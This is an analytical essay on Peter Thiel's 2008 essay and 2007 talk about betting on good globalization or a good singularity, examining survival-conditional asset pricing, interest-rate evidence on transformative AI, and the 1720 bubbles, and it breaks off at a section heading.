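# Peter Thiel's "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" (2008) and the argument for betting on a good singularity

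## What the essay says, and where AI comes in

"The Optimistic Thought Experiment" is an essay by the American investor Peter Thiel on how to invest in a world that might end. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published it in its journal *Policy Review* in 2008. Thiel reasons that money is worthless once the world economy has collapsed, so investors can profit only in futures where the economy survives. He concludes that they should work out what those futures look like and buy whatever does well in them. In the essay, survival depends on globalization going right. Thiel had made nearly the same argument at a conference on artificial intelligence in September 2007, but there survival depended on the singularity going right. The singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which nobody can extrapolate the future from the past. The two pieces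 share examples, jokes and some whole phrases, so they are easy to confuse.

Thiel was 40 when the essay came out. He had studied philosophy and law at Stanford, traded derivatives, and in 1998 invested $240,000 in the start-up that became the online payment company PayPal, which he then ran. Gopinath (2007) reported in *Macro Man*, a Bloomberg Markets profile, that Thiel's share of PayPal's sale to eBay was $60 million and that he owned 7 percent of Facebook. A few weeks after the sale, Thiel opened a hedge fund firm, Clarium Capital Management, in his apartment. By late 2006 it managed $2.1 billion.

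A hedge fund is a lightly regulated pool of money that can borrow heavily and bet on prices falling as well as rising. Clarium was a macro fund, which means it bet on large economic events through whichever currency, bond or commodity it expected to move most. The best-known trade of this kind is George Soros's 1992 bet that Britain would devalue the pound. In late 2006 Clarium had three such bets: that a slowing economy would lift long-term US government bonds, that the dollar would gain on the euro, and that oil production was near its peak. It typically borrowed between $3 and $8 for every dollar of its clients' money. Thiel thought most investors followed the herd, and Gopinath reports that he moved the firm out of San Francisco's financial district to keep his staff away from other money managers.

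He also had ties to the small group then worrying about advanced AI. He backed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit that wanted to make sure smarter-than-human machines would be friendly to humans. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, put his donations by that October at more than $100,000. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page credits him, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with founding its annual conference in 2006. He was also linked to his publisher, the Hoover Institution. The World Economic Forum's *Peter A. Thiel*, an undated profile from his Clarium years, lists it among the organizations on whose boards he served.

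### From doomsday to globalization

Thiel begins with a change in who predicts the end of the world. These predictions used to come from religion, and since the eighteenth century educated people have mostly thought them stupid. Since 1914, and more so since 1945, scientists and technologists have made such predictions, and anyone can read them in the *New York Times*. His main example is the spread of nuclear weapons. One country had them in 1945, and five had declared them by the later Cold War. India and Pakistan have since joined, and perhaps Israel and North Korea too. Thiel asks what happens if there are 20 nuclear powers in 2020, or 50 in 2050, and argues that at some number no stable balance exists.

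Financial markets do not reflect this, and Thiel gives two explanations. The first is that people who forecast financial doom have been wrong for so long that they have lost their money and can no longer move prices. The second, deeper explanation is that even a correct forecast of doom would not make money. Pessimists miss the gains if the world goes on, and if it ends, a chest of gold coins is worthless because there is nothing left to buy.

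A mutual fund manager might then sensibly never think about thermonuclear war. Thiel grants this "in a narrow sense", but he calls it an abdication for a macro investor, who bets on the state of the world economy. He therefore defines a "secular apocalypse" from the investor's point of view, as any future in which capitalism fails. This includes human extinction, but also a run of wars and crises that drives the rich countries into fascism or anarchy. The definition deliberately leaves out how many people survive, since a portfolio is worthless either way. As a result, the investor may ignore many more futures than just those in which everybody dies.

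Trying to invest for such futures leads to absurdities, so Thiel instead asks what must happen for there to be no secular apocalypse, and which sectors would then do surprisingly well. This is the optimistic thought experiment. Thiel's investor supposes that the dangers were real and that something averted them, and tries to identify what it was. A complacent investor also holds assets that pay only if the world survives, but expects the present to continue. Thiel compares the problem to valuing trees in a forest, where someone who never thinks about fires will pay too little for the trees that fires cannot kill.

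Thiel's clearest application of the argument comes later in the essay, where he writes that any twenty-first century in which humanity does not blow itself up should include a valuable industry devoted to real defense against destructive technologies. He calls this industry New Defense and complains that Silicon Valley's investors were ignoring it. The inference is suggestive but loose, because treaties or luck might save the world instead, and a defense that does save it might not make its shareholders rich. Thiel warns that thought experiments are "notoriously misleading" and that no evidence can falsify this one.

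Thiel uses globalization to describe what a future without an apocalypse would look like, because an apocalypse is by definition worldwide. He defines globalization as the breaking down of barriers between nations, ending in a single world market and a shift of power from countries to transnational organizations. He says the world has returned to about its previous peak, in 1913, by measures such as trade and migration. He also says it is far from any stable resting point, so the future will probably be either much more globalized than the present or much less.

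Thiel then argues by elimination. Nobody can end globalization by agreement, because a worldwide movement against it contradicts itself. No country fully opts out either, since even North Korea sells missiles and heroin abroad to pay for its rulers' cognac and German cars. The only remaining way out is a world war started by accident or miscalculation, and with modern weapons nobody would win it. Thiel concludes that every path away from globalization ends in catastrophe, so investors "have no choice but to bet on globalization."

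Thiel rules out other futures too quickly. Countries can retreat from trade one at a time, through tariffs and border controls, without coordinating. He more or less concedes this in his closing pages, where he predicts that globalization will wane in the near future and adds that a backlash "should not be confused with the end of the world"; only a wholesale rollback might mean that. If the world can become somewhat less globalized and carry on, there are futures outside his two, and some investments will do well in them.

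He also argues that not every version of globalization will do. Some end in worldwide tyranny and others in anarchy, and good globalization, the peaceful economic integration of the world, follows a narrow path between them. In a footnote he calls the bet on globalization only the necessary condition of the thought experiment. The sufficient condition would be an account of which version could save the world, which he touches on only "between the lines" because it is harder and more controversial. This leaves a large gap, since an investor who accepts the argument so far knows which futures to disregard but has only a sketch of the one to bet on.

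Thiel sees the bubbles since the 1980s as parts of one "Great Boom", a single long bet on good globalization. Since nobody would be left to count the losses if that bet failed, investors might pay far more for a share in success than its odds would ordinarily justify.

### China and "China"

Thiel spends much of the essay warning that, even if globalization is the only bet, investors should not simply buy whatever lies closest to it, which in 2007 meant Chinese shares, internet companies and hedge funds. He writes that the line between good and bad globalization is thin and that "catastrophic approximations abound". An investor can be right about the world and still buy something that shares only a name with what will succeed. Thiel uses quotation marks to distinguish the two.

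Thiel distinguishes China, the real economy, from "China", the set of shares that outsiders can buy. He considers China's growth indispensable because he sees no good future for the world in which China fails. But the insiders who control Chinese companies know when to sell, so he expects the businesses they offer to foreigners to do worse than the ones they keep. Capital controls also prop up share prices, because savers who cannot take their money abroad must choose between bank deposits that lose value to inflation and an overheated stock market. Buying "China" is therefore partly a bet that financial globalization will not arrive. Investors also have no need to hurry, since if China's growth lasts 20 years, someone who waits one year still gets most of it.

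For technology, the distinction depends on how hard a problem the company is trying to solve. A company that sells pet food online and advertises during the Super Bowl may not be a technology company at all. Large established firms are a subtler case, and Thiel names Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Cisco and HP. They gain from small changes and stand to lose from big ones, so a buyer of "technology" shares may in effect be betting against innovation. He exempts Google and Intel. A large investor could hardly buy into the new internet companies of the time instead, because almost none of them had gone public.

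Thiel distinguishes good hedge funds, which move capital from less efficient uses to more efficient ones, from "hedge funds" in quotation marks, which copy strategies that worked in the past until they stop working. He then adds that bets affect the odds, which complicates his whole scheme. Investors who overpay for shares in corrupt and badly governed countries reward the bad government, and so make good globalization less likely. He also wonders whether some markets, such as those in indentured labor or dangerous weapons, are compatible with good globalization at all.

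By the end, Thiel says that all of the day's bubbles will burst "in every possible future", including the best one. He endorses few existing positions. One is Warren Buffett's move into catastrophe insurance and reinsurance, which he thinks may be among the purest bets on the thought experiment. Otherwise he offers a general attitude, that the world is one of retail sanity and wholesale madness, a phrase he had used to Gopinath a year earlier. He means that investors price small things with great care but hardly think about large ones, so there is more money to be made on the large ones.

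### What the essay has on AI

Three short passages in the essay bear on AI. Thiel's opening list of catastrophes includes "murderous robots", between runaway global warming and engineered viruses. In defining the secular apocalypse, he says that if humanity destroys itself completely, the cause will most likely be "a runaway technological disaster", without saying which technology. He also claims that the greatest uncertainties about the future concern globalization, and in a footnote he names technology as the one other domain with equally divergent paths. He adds that combining the two, as the internet does, is almost bound to produce great booms and busts.

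The bet on a good singularity comes from the talk. The Hoover Institution's online text of the essay does not contain the terms "singularity" or "artificial intelligence", and its section on technology is about internet businesses. A reader could extend the argument to AI through the footnote, but Thiel does not do so in print.

### The talk of September 2007

Thiel gave the talk at the second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, where he was also master of ceremonies. Tickets cost $50, according to the organizers' announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007). *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports that about 600 people attended. In the announcement, Thiel conceded that AI was "taking longer than many people thought it would", but he thought that people who saw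 nothing important going on were living in a fantasy. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) records him saying in his welcome that the twenty-first century would be either far greater than the twentieth or far more terrible, and almost the same sentence appears near the end of the essay.

MIRI lists the talk as "Financial markets and the Singularity". Thiel started from a bell curve of possible futures, with the ordinary ones under the hump and the extreme ones in the tails. He said the tails are much fatter than people think, meaning that extreme outcomes are likelier than a normal curve would suggest, and he thought those outcomes would also be bigger than people expect. *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity*, Wired's report of the talk, gives the two extremes as a successful singularity, which would mean "the biggest boom ever", and an unsuccessful one, which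 would probably blow up the whole world. Thiel also mentioned the chest of gold coins again, adding that a robot might take it.

The rest of the argument follows the pattern of the essay. Nobody can invest in the bad versions of the singularity, so an investor who believes in it has no choice but to bet on the good one, and the best investments will be the most aggressive bets. The booms of the previous 25 or 30 years were early bets on the singularity or on proxies for it. Japan fits this version better than the essay's, since in the 1980s it was promoting what it called fifth-generation computing, a program aimed at AI. The talk treats globalization as one of the proxies and so ranks it below technology, the reverse of the essay, which relegates technology to a footnote.

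Thiel was also more definite in the talk about what winning would look like. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* quotes him from the video as expecting "one entity or one company or one team" to take over the whole world and become worth more than everything else put together. The closest claim in the essay is an ordinary one about an industry. In a footnote, he says that internet businesses serve a global market, so the winner takes nearly all of it. If the claim in the talk is right, diversification is much less useful, because a portfolio without the one winner misses most of the value in the world.

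*Singularity summit* (2007), a blogger's notes on the recorded talks, called the part about investing for the singularity "goofy" but found the remarks near the end about Buffett's positions "quite interesting".

Thiel concluded that most of the booms would prove fake, but that they could not all be fake. "One of them is going to be real", he said, or else the world would end. This holds only if a good singularity and an apocalypse are the only possibilities, and he gave no reason to think they are. Progress in computing might slow down and stay slow. Every boom would then have been fake, the world would still exist, and ordinary investments would have paid ordinary returns.

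Thiel raised this possibility himself in an interview with the journalist Ronald Bailey between sessions of the same Summit. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, he said that if Moore's Law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years) stopped tomorrow, the hopes for AI might be "deferred by centuries". Asked whether he was betting on a singularity, he answered that it would be a one-time event and nobody could put a number on its probability. He added that nobody could have put a number on the probability of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century either, but people would have done well to worry about one. The essay has a similar disclaimer about globalization. Thiel's "singularity" in the interview also covers more than AI, since enhanced human brains, biotechnology or nanotechnology might each bring it about.

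Bailey asked Thiel about the proposal by Bill Joy, former chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, that humanity give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they are too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave them up, others would develop them, perhaps the Chinese military or terrorist groups, and that only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone. He preferred to "hit the accelerator really hard" so that free countries would get there first, because he expected development there to be more benign. His reply depends on that expectation and on the assumption that going faster does not itself make an accident more likely, but he defended neither in the interview.

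He also explained there why he gave money to the Singularity Institute. His rule was to fund work that would benefit everybody but that no market would pay for, and that would take 20 to 40 years, too long for a company. This rule fits a little oddly with the talk's claim that an investor has no choice but to bet on a good singularity, since by Thiel's own account no investor can profit from funding the research meant to make it good.

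### A singularity that comes too late

At the October 2009 Summit in New York, Thiel took up the case that his 2007 talk had left out. He asked the audience to vote on which of seven threats worried them most. Notaro (2009), in *Singularity Summit Coverage*, lists them as Iranian nuclear weapons, biological terrorism, unfriendly robots, a totalitarian world state, global warming, runaway nanotechnology, and a singularity that does not happen soon enough. A blogger for the journal The New Atlantis, who was in the room, estimated that 10 percent of hands went up for the robots and 30 percent for the delayed singularity, amid laughter. Thiel was serious about the delay, which he said was perhaps the most dangerous scenario of all.

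Thiel argued that all credit is a claim on the future, and that borrowers can repay only if the economy grows about as much as lenders expected. Americans had once expected technology to make them rich and idle, but he said real wages had not risen since 1973. He saw the financial crisis of the previous two years as a technology crisis, in which the promised growth had failed to arrive. Global stability therefore depended on a "Good Singularity". Notaro adds, from the discussion afterwards, that Thiel thought capitalism in crisis turns into totalitarianism. If so, a long delay ends in a secular apocalypse as the essay defines it, and the third possibility becomes the second.

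The blogger for The New Atlantis compared the argument to a poker player who claims the pot because he has already promised his winnings to the landlord. He asked Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits, and Thiel answered that there might be another collapse, which people would have to deal with then. A simpler objection is that the growth needed to repay debts can also come from cheaper energy, better medicine or the industrialization of poor countries. The argument shows at most that a long stagnation would be dangerous, not that only smarter-than-human intelligence could prevent one.

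Thiel sat on a panel about venture capital at the same Summit. He said that the singularity had some bearing on how to invest, and that it was a good time to put money into biotechnology. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Thiel did not seem enthusiastic when an audience member asked, with some annoyance, why none of the panelists had mentioned investing in AI. Another panelist took up the idea and got the applause.

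## Does it make sense to ignore the futures in which everything is lost?

Thiel's Hoover Institution essay supports its claim about extreme valuations with a single numerical example. In it, a share will be worth $100 if globalization succeeds, which has a 1 in 10 chance, and the alternative is "too terrible to consider". The share's expected value today is $10 (0.1 × $100), but it is worth $100 in every future where its owner survives. Thiel asks whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, "and indeed any price up to $100". He does not quite answer, but suggests that a perceived lack of alternatives could raise prices a lot.

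The $100 is the share's survival-conditional value, which is its average value over only the futures in which its owner can still use the money. The $10 is its average value over all futures. Which of the two an investor should use depends on what else she could do with her money.

### Ten dollars or a hundred

Suppose she has $50 and can buy either the share, which costs $50, or $50 of treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Suppose also that the bills pay no interest and become worthless if globalization fails. If it succeeds, she ends up with $100 from the share or $50 from the bills. If it fails, she has nothing either way. The share is the better purchase, and it would still be better at $99. The odds of success don't affect the choice because they multiply both payoffs. At a 10% chance, she compares 0.1 × $100 with 0.1 × $50, and the share is still worth twice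 as much as the bills.

Now suppose she could spend the money on a holiday. She would enjoy the holiday whatever happened to the world afterwards, while the share gives her a 1 in 10 chance of $100. If she is neither impatient nor averse to risk, she should pay no more than $10 for the share.

Real savers can buy the bill or spend the money on a holiday now. If they know that the bill promises $100 in a future that has only a 1 in 10 chance of arriving, they will prefer the holiday unless the bill sells for about $10, the same price as the share. Whoever buys it at that price earns 900 percent if the world survives. So no one should pay more for the share than for a bill that promises the same $100, and that bill sells for close to $100 only if the people who buy bills have forgotten the danger. When they remember it, bill prices fall and interest rates rise.

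Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove a general version of this. For two assets that pay out on the same future date,

V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M·Y | M > 0] / E[M·Y′ | M > 0].

Here V is the price today, Y and Y′ are the two payouts, E is an average over futures, and M is how much investors today value a dollar in each future. In futures where nobody can use money, M is zero. The probability of those futures appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Thiel is therefore right about the choice between investments, but his reasoning does not apply to the choice between investing and spending, which sets the general level of prices.

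### When something is left

The cancellation works only if M is zero, meaning that nothing the investor could have bought would be of any use to her in the failed futures. Suppose her $50 in bills would still be worth $20 in those futures. On average the bills are then worth 0.1 × $50 + 0.9 × $20 = $23, while the $50 share is still worth only $10, so the most she should pay for the share is about $22. If the share costs $50, the bills are the better choice as long as they keep more than about $5.60 of their value in the failed futures. The case for the bills is stronger if she dislikes risk, because $20 matters more to someone in a ruined country than an extra $50 does to someone in a rich one.

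The argument therefore holds for human extinction but fails for many of the lesser collapses that Thiel counts as a secular apocalypse. People living under fascism or anarchy still need food, so a farm or a bank account abroad may be worth a great deal to them. Thiel could reply that nobody knows in advance which assets will escape confiscation. This uncertainty lowers the average value of each asset, but it would have to lower it by almost nine-tenths to justify a price of $50 a share.

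The essay is also in tension with itself when Thiel suggests that the very high prices of his day may indirectly show how narrow the path to safety is. If investors ignore the odds of disaster, prices cannot measure those odds. An investor choosing between the share and bills that would be worthless if we fail would pay the same for the share whether the chance of success was 1 in 10 or 9 in 10. If investors do consider the odds, because they can spend their money instead, then greater danger lowers the price of every investment, and high prices are a sign of safety.

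A narrower version of the claim makes sense. Thiel says investors in 1999 would not have risked so much on internet shares if they had believed there might be a future anywhere else. If only a few industries can prosper in the surviving futures, money will crowd into them and their prices will rise relative to everything else. These relative prices reflect how investors picture the surviving futures, but not how likely survival is, and overconfidence alone would produce the same prices.

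Thiel's other example is reinsurance, the insurance that insurance companies buy against very large claims. Like the buyer of the $100 share, a reinsurer profits if the world survives, but it collects its money up front and pays only if there is a disaster. At Thiel's odds, a policy that promises $100 if globalization fails should cost about $90. But if failure would leave no courts and no claimants, the reinsurer can sell the policy for $5 and keep the money. Thiel therefore saw Warren Buffett's move into reinsurance, through his company Berkshire Hathaway, as a bet on survival.

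In a footnote, Thiel considers four outcomes for such a reinsurer. In a quiet year it keeps the whole premium. After a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, it can charge more for new policies, and he notes that insurance shares rose afterwards. A surprise nuclear bomb would cause significant losses, though he expects a government bailout or the cancellation of policies to reduce them. In the worst case, no market or government remains, and nobody is left to collect. The bomb is the weak point in the argument, because the investor must not ignore a catastrophe large enough to ruin a reinsurer but too small to end the world. Thiel sets that risk aside by trusting the government to step in.

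### Interest rates as a test

If interest rates reflect fear of the end, anyone can look for it there. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish did so for AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. One of their slogans for the post, which they mark as directed against Thiel, is "You can short the apocalypse", where to short something means to bet that its price will fall.

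Their starting point is a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation:

r = ρ + σg.

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, σ is how much people want to even out their spending over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, so lenders become scarce and the rate goes up. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, should therefore raise real rates whether it is aligned with human interests and makes everyone rich or is unaligned and kills everyone.

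If there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead next year, a person who borrows $10 at no interest will repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is attractive until the interest rate reaches 100 percent. By the same reasoning, a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction adds about 2 percentage points to the interest rate. Thiel's 1 in 10 chance would add about 2.5 points if it meant the chance of surviving from 2008 to the end of the century. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, an increase in growth from 2 percent to 30 percent would raise the real rate from 3 percent to 31 percent.

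Chow and his co-authors then used a fuller version of the equation with a forecast from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a chance of 2 percent a year at first, rising to 4 percent. They assumed that it would end the world in 15 percent of cases and otherwise raise growth to 30 percent a year. The resulting 30-year real rate was 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent with no prospect of such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. A 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong. The share of cases that end in extinction hardly affects the result. Raising it from zero to 100 percent moves the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. A high real rate would therefore be evidence that investors expected something enormous,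 but not of whether they expected to survive it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the link between growth and real interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real rates. These data covered the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and went back to 1985 at the earliest. For a wider sample of 89 countries, they subtracted professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields and adjusted for default risk where they could. Higher real rates went with higher expected growth, and tended to be followed by higher growth over the next few decades. They have no comparable evidence for extinction, because there is no historical record of how likely it was.

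One objection to the extinction half of the theory is based on a rule from card games called playing to your outs. A player in a losing position does best to assume that the remaining cards can save her, and to play accordingly. By the same reasoning, someone who fears the end of the world would keep saving for the futures in which it doesn't happen, and borrowing for a last party would be a bad strategy that few people follow. Thiel's own advice is similar, and if everyone took it, the risk of extinction would not affect interest rates.

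The analogy leaves out that a saver gives up something she could have enjoyed today, whereas a card player gets nothing out of a hand except a chance to win it. There is also some evidence that people invest more in the future when they expect to live longer. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. Huntington's disease cuts life expectancy to around 60, and people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people could still leave money to their children, but extinction would take away that reason to save too. Expecting extinction should therefore have a stronger effect, provided people believe in it as firmly as they believe a medical test.

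### What rates have done since

Real rates have gone up since the 2023 post. The 10-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. It was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95 percent four days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in 10-year yields between late February and late September was in the real rate, so fear of inflation does not explain the recent part of the rise.

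It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. Halperin discussed the question in March, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 percent, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He attributed the rise since the pandemic mostly to central banks fighting inflation, and thought AI companies' borrowing for data centers was probably adding to it. In the 2023 model, a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate, about as much as the rate had risen since the end of 2022. So current rates are compatible with investors giving such AI a modest chance, but they are still far below what the model implies if investors expect it within a few years.

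Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in rates instead of their level, in a paper first circulated in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. They measured how US government bond yields moved in the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the theory above, impressive new models should have pushed yields up. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Comparison with thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates suggests that the fall in yields between 15 trading days before a release and 15 trading days after it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for longer windows.

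Under the simplest model, each release made investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless plenty, was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large. They can also rule out part of this interpretation with the formula given earlier. If only the odds of extinction had changed, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date should have kept the same relative price. For longer maturities the relative price moved, so a change in those odds can't be the whole explanation.

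There are several possible explanations. In Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca describes a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may end up poorer. A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from another model, in which households push rates up by racing to accumulate wealth before the technology arrives. AI might also make government debt safer by raising tax revenue, though the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases. The type of AI model released also seems to matter. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose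 around the release of models that anyone can download.

These results make interest rates a less reliable gauge of expected growth, since economists no longer agree even on whether higher expected growth raises or lowers rates. They weaken the point against Thiel less, because a higher risk of death raises real rates in all the standard models that Chow and colleagues reviewed. Investors who feared extinction would have a reason to lend less, and Thiel's example leaves out that choice.

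### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives a different reason to pay a high price for a stake in the winners. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the preface, and AI agents produced most of the rest. In the paper's model, a typical household lives partly on wages. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, which makes the economy 50 percent larger but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15 percent to 32 percent, so their stocks pay off just when the household needs money. The household would like to insure itself fully, but it cannot buy stakes in AI companies that are private or do not exist yet, so it bids up the public AI stocks.

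With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares in Chen's model cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. Thiel tells investors to buy what does well in good futures because nothing matters in the bad ones. The household in Chen's model buys the same shares to protect itself against a future that is bad for it but in which money still matters a great deal.

Extinction weakens this motive. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the two figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, and AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as others instead of twice as much. This is consistent with the rule that the odds of extinction cancel, because extinction here removes only futures with a singularity, which makes a singularity less likely among the futures that remain. If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent and a fifth of singularities are fatal, the household has a 0.8 percent chance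 of living through one. The model gives the same ratio of 1.7 for a 0.8 percent chance of a singularity with no extinction.

This is a problem for the advice in Thiel's 2007 talk to bet on a good singularity. If AI is what might destroy the world, then AI is more likely to have never become powerful in the futures where the world survives than in futures overall. So an investor who counts only surviving futures should put less weight on a singularity than she otherwise would, and more on ordinary businesses in a world where progress stalled.

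### Being paid first

Thiel claims that a correct forecast of doom cannot make money. That is true of any asset that pays out after the disaster, but a forecaster can profit from a bet that pays out beforehand. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Thiel had funded. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

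The bet is in effect a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5 percent a year after inflation, which he doesn't have to repay if he is right. If he values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, the bet is worth taking when he thinks doom by 2030 is more likely than not. A bank loan at a lower rate would have been better for him, since he would escape repayment in the same futures. Caplan, like Thiel's investor, gets a good return in every future in which he can spend it.

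Such bets are hard to make on a large scale. The pessimist has to spend the money before the end to benefit from it, and has to be able to repay it if the end doesn't come, so a cautious lender will ask for security that ties up as much as he lends. Chow and colleagues also suggest shorting long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. A rise of 3 percentage points would cut the value of a fund with an average maturity of around 20 years by about 60 percent. That trade pays only if other investors notice the danger while there is still time to collect, and a sudden catastrophe would leave it worthless. Borrowing to spend, or to fund research that might prevent the catastrophe, does not depend on other investors noticing the danger.

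The essay holds up better as advice about what to buy than about how much to pay. Jackson Wagner reads it in this more favorable way, as a claim that investors undervalue the things a surviving world would turn out to have needed. Suppose a company makes a defense against some new weapon. In 50 of 100 possible futures the weapon is never a threat, in 10 the defense saves the world, and in 40 everything is lost. A share in the company is worth $100 in the 10 futures where the defense saves the world and nothing in the others. An investor who averages over all 100 futures values the share at $10. If she treats a bill promising $100 as perfectly safe, she values the share at a tenth of the bill. But the bill also fails in the 40 lost futures. In the 60 that survive, the share is worth about $17 on average, a sixth of the bill, so she has undervalued it by two-fifths relative to the bill.

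The same arithmetic supports Wagner's caveat about low risks. If the weapon is a threat in only 2 futures out of 100 and the defense works in one of them, the share is worth $1.00 averaged over all 100 futures and $1.01 averaged over the 99 that survive.

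## Three centuries of bubbles as evidence

Thiel admits that nobody can test his thought experiment, so he relies on historical evidence. He claims that almost every financial bubble has been "a serious miscalculation about the true probability of successful globalization". Investors come to believe that the world is about to become a single market, pay too much for whatever would profit from it, and sell when that future looks less likely. He thinks the bubbles since the 1980s follow this pattern but are parts of one Great Boom, which must end differently. If good globalization succeeds, the high prices were right and there was no bubble. If it fails, no economy will be left in which another bubble could form, so the Great Boom will have been the last and greatest one. The blogger Casnocha (2008), who admired the essay, wrote in *Peter Thiel’s Optimistic Thought Experiment* that he had read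 it twice and still could not see how bubbles depend on the level of globalization.

### The companies of 1720

Thiel starts with the two manias of 1720. In France, the financier John Law tried to rescue a nearly bankrupt kingdom by turning its debts into shares in the Mississippi Company, which was to profit from the New World. At the peak, Thiel writes, the company was worth almost as much as France, though all of Louisiana had only a few thousand French settlers. To revive confidence, the company paraded hired laborers through Paris with picks and shovels, as if they were leaving to mine gold. The shares fell again when people learned that almost none of the laborers had boarded a ship. In Britain, the South Sea Company promised trade with Spanish America, and Thiel dates its collapse to a letter in which Philip V of Spain refused to open his ports. British shares did not regain their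 1720 level until 1815.

In *New Evidence on the First Financial Bubble* (2009), Frehen, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst provide a much better test than these two stories. They collected the share prices of 26 Dutch companies from a Leiden newspaper, added London prices, and compared how much different kinds of shares rose. If investors had simply been irrational, all shares should have risen about equally. If investors had been excited about swapping government debt for shares, the shares of other financial companies should have risen sharply too.

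Neither happened. The four large companies in the Atlantic trade rose to between 7 and 10 times their starting prices. The British and Dutch East India companies, which traded with Asia, rose far less, and the Dutch one did not even double. Banks lagged as well, and no Dutch company was founded to copy the debt swaps. Investors had some reason to favor the Atlantic companies, because recent wars had weakened Spain's hold on American trade. This supports Thiel's theory, but the trade was largely in enslaved Africans, whom the South Sea Company had the sole right to sell to Spanish America. The slave trade makes the company a strange forerunner of good globalization, and Thiel does not mention it.

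But insurers and manufacturers rose more than the Atlantic companies. Frehen and colleagues took the peak share prices of 45 British companies from a satirical print of 1721. Insurers peaked on average at 2,013 percent above face value, manufacturers at 1,166 percent and Atlantic traders at 895 percent. The sample has only four Atlantic traders and eight insurers, so the exact ranking means little. Thiel could count the marine insurers as support for his theory because their business depended on shipping. It is harder to count the manufacturers, and investors in insurance had another reason for excitement, because the first publicly traded insurance corporations received their charters in 1720.

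The crash also looks different from Thiel's account. The two largest insurers peaked on August 26, more than three weeks before South Sea shares began to collapse. Frehen and colleagues think the most likely trigger was a legal action against companies that had operated outside their charters, and that news of a lost fleet from Jamaica hurt one insurer further. Three British companies lost about 30 percent in a week, enough to make people who had bought with borrowed money sell their other shares. The Bubble Act, Parliament's ban on new joint-stock companies, became law in June, three months before South Sea shares collapsed, though Thiel presents it as a reaction to the crash.

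Some of Thiel's details come from Charles Mackay's *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, a Victorian bestseller that historians distrust. One is the story of a promoter who sold shares in "an undertaking of great advantage; but nobody to know what it is" and fled with the money. The mathematician Odlyzko (2020) shows in *An undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is* that the story is apocryphal and that Mackay basically copied it from an earlier writer, though the truth was only a little less wild. In December 1719 pranksters advertised an "extraordinary scheme" for an insurance company, gave no details, and sold several hundred permits to subscribe at a shilling each. They then offered refunds and said they had been testing the public's credulity. The correction does little harm to Thiel's theory, because most of the real projects of 1720 were ordinary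 ventures in trade or insurance.

### Railways, radio and electricity

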